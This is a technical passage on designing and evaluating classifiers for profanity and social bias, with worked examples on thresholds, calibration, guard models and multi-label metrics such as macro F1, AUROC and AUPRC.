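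One alternative is ordinal regression with cumulative thresholds. It replaces the five-way choice with four yes-or-no questions (whether the rating is above 0, above 1, above 2 and above 3) and adds up the binary cross-entropy for each. The first detector assigns probability 1 to the correct answer on the first three questions and 0.4 on the last, so its loss is still 0.92. The second assigns 0.4 to the correct answer on all four, so its loss is 3.67. The method learns a separate cut-off for each question, so it doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are equal in size.

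### One encoder or several

A developer who wants to detect profanity and nine types of bias can train ten encoders or give one encoder ten outputs. KoMultiText tries both approaches. Separate encoders take about ten times as much computation to run, but the developer can retrain one without affecting the others. With a shared encoder, a rare category may benefit from what the network learns about common ones. However, extra training on one category, such as religion, may make the detector worse on another, such as age.

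A classifier can detect bias first and then assign categories to the biased comments, or it can predict both at once. Sahoo and colleagues tested both designs with BERT on ToxicBias in 2022. Their model for predicting both at once had six outputs, one for bias and five for the categories. Each F1 score below is the average of the score for comments that have the category and the score for those that don't.

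| Category | Test comments with this bias | Pipeline F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 252 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Religion | 196 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| LGBTQ | 82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 41 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Political | 26 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The pipeline's 96% accuracy on political bias is no better than that of a classifier that never flags it, since only 26 of the 650 test comments were political. Such a classifier would have an F1 of 0.98 for the non-political comments and 0 for the political ones, which averages 0.49, the same as the pipeline's score. The pipeline apparently found no political bias, and its gender scores suggest that it found little or no gender bias either.

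The joint model was better in every category but worse at deciding whether a comment was biased at all, with an F1 of 0.49 against the pipeline's 0.64. Its accuracy on that decision was 81%, compared with 80% for always answering "biased".

The joint model had also learned to treat the names of groups as evidence of prejudice. It labelled "Quran is a holy book" as religious bias and a remark about black holes as racial bias. This is unsurprising, since 87% of the training dataset's comments about Muslims were biased. Sahoo and colleagues then added 7,219 counter-narratives, which are replies written to rebut hate speech, so that the network saw more harmless sentences about the same groups. Both mistakes disappeared, and F1 for detecting bias rose to 0.86 in both arrangements. (If some of the added texts also went into the test set, part of that gain came from an easier test.)

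A second classifier can also check the first one's flags. Nagireddy and colleagues' early detector flagged text that repeated a stereotype without endorsing it, so they trained a second model on synthetic pairs of biased and unbiased statements. In their cascade, a text counts as biased only if both models flag it. They tested this on 10,396 texts, half hate speech and half rebuttals. The first detector alone wrongly flagged 82% of the rebuttals and missed 5% of the hate speech, while the cascade wrongly flagged 33% and missed 8%. The second model alone did nearly as well as the cascade, with 37% wrongly flagged and 4% missed, so most of the improvement came from the new training data rather than from having two stages.

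### Tagging the biased words

Powers and colleagues built GUS-Net, a detector that labels every token rather than the whole text, so a reviewer can see where the problem is. Its three categories are generalisations, unfairness (harsh or offensive descriptions) and stereotypes. In "Women are gossips", "Women" is a generalisation, "gossips" is unfair, and the whole phrase is a stereotype.

Labels can overlap, so GUS-Net gives each token six independent outputs, two per category. In each pair, one output marks the beginning of a biased phrase and the other marks its continuation. If none of the six passes its threshold, GUS-Net labels the token neutral.

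The training data is largely artificial. Powers and colleagues used a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to write positive and negative statements and questions about groups ranging from Sikhs to short people. They chose it partly because it lacked built-in safeguards that might have skewed the sentences. GPT-4o then suggested tags, which five annotators checked and corrected. The resulting dataset contains 3,739 short texts, with about 69,700 tokens in total. On texts that two people annotated, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, far above the figures for media bias. But blunt synthetic sentences are probably easier to label than news, and annotators who start from the same machine suggestions will tend to agree.

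Most tokens are neutral, so an ordinary loss rewards a network for ignoring the rest. GUS-Net uses focal loss, which for each output is

$$L = -\alpha\, y\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p \;-\; (1-\alpha)(1-y)\,p^{\gamma}\log(1-p)$$

The factor with the exponent $\gamma$ shrinks the loss on easy tokens. With $\gamma = 2$, a biased token that the network scores at 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual loss, while one it scores at 0.4 keeps 36%. The factor $\alpha$ is a class weight. GUS-Net sets it to 0.65, which weights biased tokens 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, times as heavily as neutral ones.

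The published macro average is an F1 of 0.80, but that includes 0.95 for neutral tokens, which are easy. The scores for the bias categories are 0.90 for stereotypes, 0.74 for generalisations and 0.61 for unfairness, an average of 0.75. GUS-Net finds only 49% of the unfair tokens. (Its precision there is 0.69, and those two figures give an F1 of about 0.57, slightly below the published one.)

When Powers and colleagues replaced focal loss with ordinary cross-entropy, overall precision rose from 0.82 to 0.93 but recall fell from 0.77 to 0.63, the same kind of trade-off as in the age-bias example. The class weight $\alpha$ seems to matter more than the focusing parameter $\gamma$. Macro F1 ranged between 0.42 and 0.80 when they varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, but only between 0.76 and 0.80 when they varied $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 4. The loss can't fully explain GUS-Net's lead, because Powers and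 colleagues list the same loss settings for RoBERTa, which scored 0.05 on unfairness.

They also ran GUS-Net on BABE, a collection of news sentences in which experts had marked the biased words. The share of words that GUS-Net tagged correlated modestly (0.42) with the share the experts marked, and some of the disagreement must come from BABE's different definition of bias. More data would not help tagging explain a sentence that is biased only as a whole. No single word in the sentence about the chief executive is prejudiced, and a reviewer who saw only "surprising" highlighted might wonder what was wrong with it.

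### Putting the definition to a language model

The fourth design uses a generative model, one that writes text token by token. Padhi and colleagues give Granite Guardian the user's message, the reply if there is one, and a definition of the risk, then ask whether the text is harmful under that definition. The model must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". Changing the definition does not require retraining, unlike adding a category to an encoder.

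Before a generative model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A program can read the probabilities of the two answers and compute a score:

$$p_{\text{risk}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies the same calculation, written as a softmax over two label tokens, to models that take images as well as text as input.

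Padhi and colleagues add up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer among the 20 most likely tokens. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.05. Counting only the capitalised forms gives "yes" a score of 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. Counting all four gives 0.45/0.85, or 0.53, which changes the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. As they describe it, the rule counts any token that contains "yes" or "no", so "now" would count as a no. Word lists that match parts of words make the same mistake when they flag "class", but it rarely matters here because such tokens are unlikely answers.

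Girón and colleagues found that a model may refuse to answer because the text is hateful, or give an explanation without a clear verdict. When this happens, their program adds the opening of the required answer to the model's output and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They also replace the direct question about hate speech with ten narrower ones, such as whether the text targets a protected group or contains a slur. A small decision tree turns the ten answers into a label. A moderator can follow how the tree reached its decision, but each text takes ten runs of the model.

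Wording can change these detectors' scores even when the meaning stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that the scores of Llama Guard 3, Meta's detector, varied between paraphrases of replies that merely agreed with the user. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed requests to several such detectors a little at a time and found that the scores rose sharply when an alarming phrase appeared. They also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 correctly passed 95% of them, while the smaller Granite Guardian passed only 28%.

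Their own detector, LLaDA-Guard, instead hides parts of the text and measures whether the "safe" or the "unsafe" label makes the hidden words easier to predict, so every word contributes to the score. It let through 88% of the harmless requests. All these tests concern harmful content in general, so they don't show how well any of the detectors would handle profanity or social bias separately.

### Choosing thresholds and checking probabilities

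A developer should choose a separate threshold for each category, using labelled texts that the network has not trained on. A program tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best meets a goal, such as the highest F1 or the highest recall that keeps precision above, say, 0.8. Powers and colleagues tune all six of GUS-Net's thresholds to maximise macro F1.

Choosing a threshold on a development set works badly when the category is rare. The ToxicBias development set, which is used for this, contains only 20 comments with political bias. Each one accounts for five percentage points of recall, so two or three odd comments could shift the best threshold a long way.

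The final test needs a third set of texts, because any setting chosen to suit one set will look better on that set than on others. Powers and colleagues say they used validation data for their experiments with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but the scores at the chosen setting match GUS-Net's test scores to two decimals in every category. If the same texts were used for both tuning and testing, the published scores are somewhat inflated.

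A good detector can score poorly if its threshold is badly placed. Lek and colleagues tested ShieldGemma 2B, a small detector from Google, on model replies from the SafeRLHF dataset. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.91, so it usually gave harmful replies higher scores than harmless ones. Yet its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.26. Padhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger version, which had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.30 at the standard threshold. Lek and colleagues use 0.5 for every model because an operator often doesn't know how common harmful texts will be. This is a fair test of detectors without tuning, but it understates how well some could perform with it.

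Qwen3Guard writes its verdict as text, so an operator can set a threshold only by reading the model's token probabilities. Lek and colleagues computed precision-recall curves for Qwen3Guard, which requires graded scores. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a detector with an adjustable threshold, therefore overstates the limitation when it argues that Qwen3Guard's text output makes such tuning impossible.

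Calibration is a separate matter. A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 really belong to the category. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\right|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. If a detector has 90% confidence in its labels for a bin of 100 texts and 70 of those labels are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.20. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, even though Qwen3Guard was better at ranking texts.

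A simple correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before the sigmoid or softmax. Dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.81. For a yes-or-no label, the texts stay in the same order, but any threshold other than 0.5 must be chosen again. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a study of detectors for images and text, temperature scaling cut one detector's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

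The same study covers a detector that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning almost always settles the verdict before the detector gives a score, so 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, and an operator can hardly adjust it. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, the detector kept about a tenth of its recall.

A detector can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 1% of replies are biased, a detector that scores every reply 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish biased replies from unbiased ones.

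### Encoders and large models in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, small fine-tuned encoders were still clearly better at classifying bias than prompted models of moderate size. In *BEADS* (Raza, Rahman and Zhang, 2024), fine-tuned BERT-type encoders reached about 85% accuracy, compared with 61% for Llama 2 7B and 53% for Mistral 7B when each was given two examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning raised these two models to 77% and 79%, so the lack of training, rather than the type of model, explained much of the gap.

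In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets about hate speech and related problems. The model averaged 70.3 over 17 test tasks, most of them scored by macro F1. The scores of the best earlier system for each task averaged 68.5, and GPT5-mini, given only a prompt, averaged 55.3.

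Almost all of the new model's average lead over the earlier systems comes from one task about misogynistic tweets, where it scored 73.4 against 42.9. Without that task, both averages are about 70.1. BERT-type encoders held the earlier record on 13 of the 17 tasks, and the new model beat seven of those records and fell short of six. One of the six was for marking the toxic part of a comment, where a group of BERT models scored 70.8, the new model 64.3 and GPT5-mini 25.9. Powers and colleagues had the same difficulty with tagging, as Llama 3.3 70B produced the right number of tags for only 58% of the test texts even after fine-tuning. The new model's advantage is that it handles all 17 tasks, whereas the earlier records belong to many separate systems.

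GPT5-mini's poor results are weaker evidence than they seem. It is a small model from 2025, and Edman and colleagues did not optimise their prompts or include the datasets' definitions and guidelines, which would presumably have helped. It still beat their fine-tuned model on three tasks.

Fine-tuning helps most when the new texts and labels resemble the training data. Girón and colleagues found that fine-tuned models usually did best on their own dataset but lost much of that advantage on others, where the ten-question method held up better. When Edman and colleagues retrained their model, leaving out each test dataset in turn, its average score fell from 70.3 to 56.4, not far above the 50.4 the same Qwen3 model reached with only a prompt. A company whose definition of bias matches no existing dataset should therefore expect to label some examples of its own, whichever design it chooses.

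## Scoring many labels at once

Precision, recall and F1 each measure performance on one label. A detector with ten labels has thirty such scores, which most papers combine into one or two. Different ways of combining them can produce very different results for the same detector, mainly because they weight rare labels differently.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 chatbot replies for profanity, gender bias and appearance bias (prejudice about how people look). A reply can have any combination of the three labels. The profanity figures are the same as in the earlier example.

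| Label | True examples (support) | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 200 | 190 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gender bias | 60 | 42 | 18 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Appearance bias | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The detector misses eight of the ten replies with appearance bias. Its accuracy on that label is still 98.9% because such replies are so rare.

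### Macro, micro and weighted F1

The macro average is the plain mean of the scores for the separate labels:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{0.950+0.700+0.267}{3} = 0.639$$

The micro average pools the counts before calculating anything. The three labels together have 234 hits, 31 false alarms and 36 misses:

$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2\times 234}{2\times 234+31+36} = 0.875$$

Weighted F1 is a mean of the separate scores in which each label counts in proportion to its support:

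$$\text{weighted-}F_1 = \frac{200\times 0.950+60\times 0.700+10\times 0.267}{270} = 0.869$$

So the same detector scores 0.64 or 0.87. Because profanity accounts for 200 of the 270 true labels, the two higher figures mostly measure how well the detector finds profanity.

Micro F1 barely depends on the appearance bias label. If the developer switched that label off, micro F1 would rise from 0.8748 to 0.8755, because the detector would lose two hits but also three false alarms. Macro F1 would fall to 0.550. If the detector were perfect on appearance bias, micro F1 would reach only 0.896, while macro F1 would jump to 0.883.

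A recent benchmark has the same imbalance. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, asked six large language models which of nine "cognitive bias triggers" appear in each of 50 news articles. A trigger is wording that exploits a reader's mental shortcuts, and stereotyping is one of the nine. The main score is micro F1. Illusory Truth, which makes a claim more believable by repeating it, appears in 45 of the articles, and the Bandwagon Effect in only seven. A model that missed all seven but made no other mistake would have a micro F1 of 0.98 and a macro F1 of 0.89. A model that answered "Illusory Truth" for every article, and nothing else, would still get a micro F1 of 0.45. (Fettach and De Bie do also look at individual triggers, and found for example that the models reported Negativity Bias in 39 articles on average, against 23 in the correct labels.)

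Macro F1 may have a flaw too. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) argue in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that it gives rare labels more than equal weight. In their example, one label applies to half of the texts and another to a tenth. A detector that flags every text for both labels gets an F1 of 0.67 on the first and 0.18 on the second, for an average of 0.42. Detecting the common label perfectly would raise the average to 0.59, while detecting the rare one perfectly would raise it to 0.84. Similarly, in the chatbot replies, correcting all 20 profanity errors would add 0.017 to macro F1, while correcting the 11 appearance errors would add 0.244.

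Whether that is a flaw depends on what the score is for. An operator who wants to know how much of the flagged material is correctly flagged, and how much the detector misses overall, can reasonably use micro F1. But micro F1 is poor evidence for a researcher's claim that a detector "covers nine types of bias", because that is a claim about each of the nine. Papers seldom explain why their metric suits their purpose. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, collected the reasons papers give for choosing a metric and found that many were little more than a mention of label imbalance.

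Weighted F1 is the hardest of the three to defend. Opitz proves that it can fall when a classifier gets something right. If the detector had raised 30 false alarms for appearance bias rather than 3, its weighted F1 would be 0.8628. If the test set then gained one more reply with appearance bias and the detector caught it, weighted F1 would drop to 0.8616, because the extra example gives more weight to the detector's worst label.

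Opitz is more favourable to macro recall, the mean of the recall scores, partly because it doesn't change when a category becomes more or less common in the test set. His analysis covers tasks where each text belongs to exactly one class, so a classifier that overuses one class loses recall on the others. But when labels can overlap, a detector that put all three labels on every reply would have a macro recall of 1. The fix is to treat "no appearance bias" as a class too and average its recall with the recall for appearance bias, which gives (0.200 + 0.997) / 2, or 0.60.

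### Hamming loss and exact match

Hamming loss is the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. The detector makes 3,000 decisions, three for each reply, and gets 67 of them wrong:

$$\text{Hamming loss} = \frac{31+36}{3{,}000} = 0.022$$

The loss of 2.2% is low partly because 2,699 of the decisions are correct answers of "no". A program that never flagged anything would have a Hamming loss of 0.09. Switching off the appearance label alone would lower the loss slightly, from 0.0223 to 0.0220.

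One minus the Hamming loss is the accuracy over all decisions, here 0.978. Opitz's statement that micro F1 equals accuracy is correct for tasks with exclusive classes but not for overlapping labels. Here micro F1 is lower, at 0.875, because it leaves out the correct "no" answers.

Exact-match accuracy, or subset accuracy, is the share of texts for which every label is right. It can't be calculated from the table because it depends on how many errors fall on the same replies. If all 67 errors are on different replies, exact match is 93.3%. If they overlap as much as possible, they affect only 36 replies and exact match is 96.4%. The baseline is also high, because between 730 and 800 of the replies have no label, and a program that never flags anything gets all of those right.

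Exact match gets harder as the number of labels grows. A detector that is right 95% of the time on each of nine labels, with independent errors, gets all nine right for only 63% of texts. The models in *BAIT*, for example, came close to human agreement on individual triggers but rarely found an article's full set. Exact match also scores a reply with one wrong label the same as a reply with nine wrong, so it suits cases where someone will act on the whole set of labels.

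Another option is to calculate an F1 for each text and average the results. The documentation for *f1_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, calls this the "samples" average. It can mislead when most texts are clean. A clean reply with no flags has no hits, false alarms or misses, so its F1 is zero divided by zero, which the function counts as 0 by default. Under this default, a perfect detector would score between 0.20 and 0.27 on the 1,000 replies.

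### Two formulas called macro F1

The macro F1 above is the mean of the F1 scores. Other papers average the precisions, average the recalls, and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The mean precision in the example is 0.683 and the mean recall is 0.617, so this version gives

$$\frac{2\times 0.683\times 0.617}{0.683+0.617} = 0.648$$

instead of 0.639. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second formula never gives the lower figure and that the gap can be as large as 0.5. The gap is widest when some categories have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse. In their starkest case a classifier sorts 10,200 items into two classes and gets 10,000 of them wrong. The F1 for each class is 0.02, so the first formula gives 0.02. The second gives 0.505.

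Their theorem is about mutually exclusive classes. But their expression for the gap depends only on each category's precision and recall, so the inequality and the limit of 0.5 also apply to overlapping labels.

A gap of 0.009 hardly matters by itself, but the two formulas can also rank detectors differently. A rival detector could be identical to the original except that it flags only one reply for appearance bias, correctly. Its precision on that label would be 1.00, its recall 0.10 and its F1 0.18. The rival would score lower than the original under the first formula (0.611 against 0.639) but higher under the second (0.703 against 0.648), although it finds only one reply with appearance bias and the original finds two.

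Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the F1 scores, which is what scikit-learn calculates, and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used. When a paper doesn't, a reader can often infer the formula from the published scores. If the macro F1 is exactly the harmonic mean of the macro precision and macro recall, the paper probably used the second formula.

### Categories with no examples

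If we add a fourth label, religious bias, and none of the 1,000 replies contains any, a detector that never flags it makes no mistakes on that label. Its F1 for the label is still zero divided by zero, so whoever computes the score has to choose a value.

By default, scikit-learn uses 0 and prints a warning. Macro F1 then falls from 0.639 to 0.479 because of a label on which the detector was right every time. If the user sets the value to 1, macro F1 becomes 0.729. A third setting leaves the label out of the average, which returns macro F1 to 0.639. Micro and weighted F1 are the same under all three settings.

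Leaving the label out seems the most sensible choice, since a test set without religious bias can't show whether the detector can find it. But a single false alarm for religious bias changes the label's F1 from undefined to exactly 0. The label then returns to the average, and macro F1 falls from 0.639 to 0.479. A paper with empty or nearly empty categories therefore needs to report how many labels went into its average.

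### Why a high AUROC can go with poor precision

Unlike all the scores so far, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate (the share of negative texts that the detector flags) for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

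Suppose that at some threshold the detector could find 80% of the replies with appearance bias at a false alarm rate of 5%. A curve that runs through this point in straight lines has an area of 0.875, which most readers would take for a good result. But 5% of 990 is about 50 false alarms, against 8 hits:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{8}{8+49.5} = 0.14$$

Six out of seven flags would be wrong. If half of all replies had appearance bias, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 94%, and AUROC would still be 0.875. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) objects to AUROC because even a small false alarm rate can mean many false detections when negatives greatly outnumber positives.

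Jigsaw's earlier contest on toxic Wikipedia comments ranked its entries by the mean of the AUROCs for the separate labels, according to the contest text copied in *toxic comments classification*. The mean gives rare and common labels equal weight, but a moderator can't tell from it, or from the AUROC for a single label, how many of the flags to expect to be right.

### The precision-recall curve and the dispute about it

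The usual alternative plots precision against recall for every threshold and takes the area under that curve, often written AUPRC. A common way to calculate it is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each true example when the texts are ranked from highest score to lowest.

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC has no fixed baseline. *Restoring balance* (2024) notes that it cannot fall below the share of positive texts and by definition rises with that share. An AUPRC of 0.30 would be thirty times the baseline for appearance bias but only one and a half times the baseline for profanity, so comparing the raw figures for two labels is misleading.

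Many researchers believe that AUPRC is simply the better measure for rare categories. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute this. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1-P(\text{negative})\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score}>t)}\right]$$

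Here $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive text, and FPR is the false alarm rate at a threshold of $t$. The important difference is the division by the share of all texts that score above $t$. This share is very small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for much more.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are biased, and a clean reply has the highest score, with a biased one second. Swapping them raises the precision at that biased reply from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.05 to average precision. Suppose also that the last of the ten biased replies is in 101st place, just behind a clean one. Swapping those two adds only about 0.0001. Either swap raises AUROC by about 0.0001, because it corrects one of 9,900 biased-clean pairs.

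McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the category is. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms cause serious problems and someone will act only on the highest-scoring texts. They recommend AUROC when misses cause serious problems, or when nobody yet knows how the detector will be used.

Their other objection concerns social bias. When one group has far more positive examples than another, improvements for that group tend to raise AUPRC the most. They simulated two groups, with positives making up 5% of one and 1% of the other, and repeatedly made whichever correction raised the chosen measure most. Under AUROC, both groups improved about equally. Under AUPRC, the group with more positives improved more, and in a more realistic version that randomly reshuffled the ranking, results for the other group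 got worse. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, but the effect grew with the difference in rates. None of these datasets consisted of text, and the formal proof assumes a perfectly calibrated model.

For a bias detector, the danger seems greatest when one label covers many groups. A developer who picks the version with the highest AUPRC on a general "bias" label could choose one that got better at detecting gender bias but worse at detecting appearance bias. Calculating AUPRC separately for each type of bias avoids this, although the same problem can occur among the groups within a type.

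Researchers still disagree about whether AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare categories. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim it is, 167 of them without a citation. *VAE-Inf* (2026) calls AUROC potentially misleading under severe imbalance and cites a 2015 comparison in favour of AUPRC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) instead argues that AUPRC is lower for rare events because it measures something else, not because AUROC overstates performance.

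Both camps have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. An AUROC of 0.875 describes how well a detector ranks texts, not how accurate its flags are. AUPRC isn't better for choosing between detectors just because its value is lower. An operator who has already set a threshold needs neither metric, since both average over thresholds the operator won't use. Precision and recall for each label at the chosen threshold are more useful.

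### What happens when thresholds maximise F1

Developers often choose the threshold for each label that gives the highest F1. Lipton and colleagues worked out where that threshold lies if the scores are well-calibrated probabilities. F1 can be written as twice the hits divided by the sum of flagged texts and true examples. Flagging one more text, with probability $s$ of being a true example, adds $2s$ to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if $2s$ is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best achievable F1:

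$$s^{*} = \frac{F_1^{*}}{2}$$

If the F1 scores in the example were the best achievable, the thresholds that maximize F1 would be 0.475 for profanity, 0.35 for gender bias and 0.13 for appearance bias. Maximizing F1 therefore means flagging a category more freely the worse the detector is at it, which few operators would choose to do deliberately.

In the extreme case, the detector has learned nothing about appearance bias and gives every reply a score of 0.01. Flagging all 1,000 replies then maximises F1 for that label. It produces 10 hits and 990 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.02, compared with 0 for flagging nothing. Macro F1 rises from 0.550 to 0.557 while micro F1 falls from 0.875 to 0.316, so a developer who tuned only for macro F1 would miss a problem that micro F1 makes obvious.

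Lipton and colleagues came across this in practice when they trained a program to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and set the thresholds to maximise macro F1. The program then assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. For "Platypus", its best F1 was below 0.0005 and its threshold was about 0.0002. With so many labels, the problem was not visible in the overall average.

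A threshold chosen this way also depends on the other texts in the batch. In Lipton and colleagues' example, a text with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it has the highest score in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold rises to 1/3 and the same text is not flagged. A threshold tuned on a test set full of biased replies may therefore work poorly on ordinary traffic.

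Finally, the choice of threshold can depend on luck when there are few true examples. Suppose the useless detector's scores differ by tiny random amounts. On 1,000 labelled replies with ten true examples, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of the ten is among the 90 highest scores. Some high threshold then has a better F1 on those replies than flagging everything, so a program searching for the best threshold will select it over flagging everything. The F1 it reports will be due purely to chance. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse.

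### How little ten examples can show

The recall of 0.20 for appearance bias comes from ten replies. Another ten could easily have given 0.10 or 0.40. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value for about 95% of possible test sets. The simplest formula would give −5% to 45%, and a negative recall is impossible. Wilson's interval works better for small numbers. With $\hat p$ as the observed share, $n$ as the number of examples and $z = 1.96$, it is

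$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 2 out of 10 this gives about 6% to 51%. The detector might find one such reply in seventeen or half of them.

This uncertainty carries over to macro F1. If the detector had caught one more of the ten replies, its F1 for appearance bias would have been 0.375 and its macro F1 0.675 instead of 0.639. If it had caught three more, its macro F1 would have been 0.735. That gain of almost ten points would look like real progress in a paper, but it would rest on three replies. If two equally good detectors disagreed on only those three, one or the other would still get all three right a quarter of the time by chance.

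Narrowing the range takes a lot of labelling. To measure a recall of about 20% to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 60 true examples. If 1% of replies have appearance bias, finding 60 means labelling about 6,000 replies. Getting within five points takes about 250 examples, or 25,000 labelled replies.

Searching for likely examples, say with a list of words about people's looks, finds more of them with less effort. But it finds mostly the obvious ones, so recall will probably look better than it is. The search also changes the proportion of biased to clean replies, which changes the precision.

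Even a narrow interval accounts only for sampling error, because the formula assumes the labels are correct. In *BAIT*, one annotator marked the Bandwagon Effect in three articles and the other in four. They gave the same answer for 45 of the 50 articles, but the counts imply that both marked the effect in only one. After a third person reviewed the labels, seven articles were labeled as containing it. Recall measured on those seven depends heavily on that review.

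### Ways to keep a weak category in view

The most informative remedy is to print the results for every label, with the number of examples and an interval.

| Label | Support | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 200 | 0.95 (0.91–0.97) | 0.95 (0.91–0.97) | 0.95 |
| Gender bias | 60 | 0.70 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 |
| Appearance bias | 10 | 0.40 (0.12–0.77) | 0.20 (0.06–0.51) | 0.27 |

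F1 is not a simple proportion, so Wilson's formula doesn't apply to it. A program can instead draw 1,000 replies at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate F1. It repeats both steps a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for macro F1.

A table doesn't show which of two detectors is better overall if one leads on profanity and the other on appearance bias. Somebody has to decide which matters more. Tables also grow quickly, and a reader of a long one will nearly always find some category with an alarming score that is due to chance.

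The minimum, here 0.27, is a single figure that a high score on another label can't mask. But it depends entirely on one label, often the one with the fewest examples, and it tends to fall as the number of labels grows. If a detector's true recall is 0.70 for each of ten types of bias, and each type has ten examples, there is still an 80% chance that at least one type will show a recall of 0.50 or lower. A minimum reported without its support and interval is therefore easy to misread, and comparing the minimums of a detector with three labels and one with ten would be unfair.

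A power mean is a compromise between the average and the minimum:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $m_i$ are the scores for the $N$ categories. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ becomes more negative the result moves towards the lowest score. With $p = -5$, the F1 scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.27 give 0.33, about half the ordinary macro F1.

Jigsaw used this exponent in a 2019 contest about a different weakness, that detectors work less well on comments that mention certain groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the scores that the contest combined, which are three AUROCs for each group. The first uses only comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't, and the third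 compares toxic comments that mention it with harmless ones that don't.

The three AUROCs can differ greatly. In a test on simple artificial sentences, an early version of Perspective's toxicity detector had a first AUROC of 0.98 for the word "homosexual", so it could tell toxic sentences containing the word from harmless ones. Its second AUROC was 0.43, which means that, more often than not, a harmless sentence with the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. A later version raised the second AUROC to 0.91. Borkan and colleagues warn that a single metric is likely to hide such details, and their paper doesn't combine the three.

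The contest combined them into one score so it could pick a winner. *HateXplain* (2020), a hate speech dataset that reuses the method, credits the power mean to the contest and gives the exponent as −5. The grading code in MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of machine-learning contests for testing AI agents, takes the power mean of each of the three AUROCs over nine groups. The final score gives equal weight to those three means and the overall AUROC. (This code first turns every prediction into a yes or no, so its AUROCs reflect one threshold rather than the whole ranking.) *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) prints the formula without the outer exponent, which would give 1.69 for a detector that scored 0.9 on every group.

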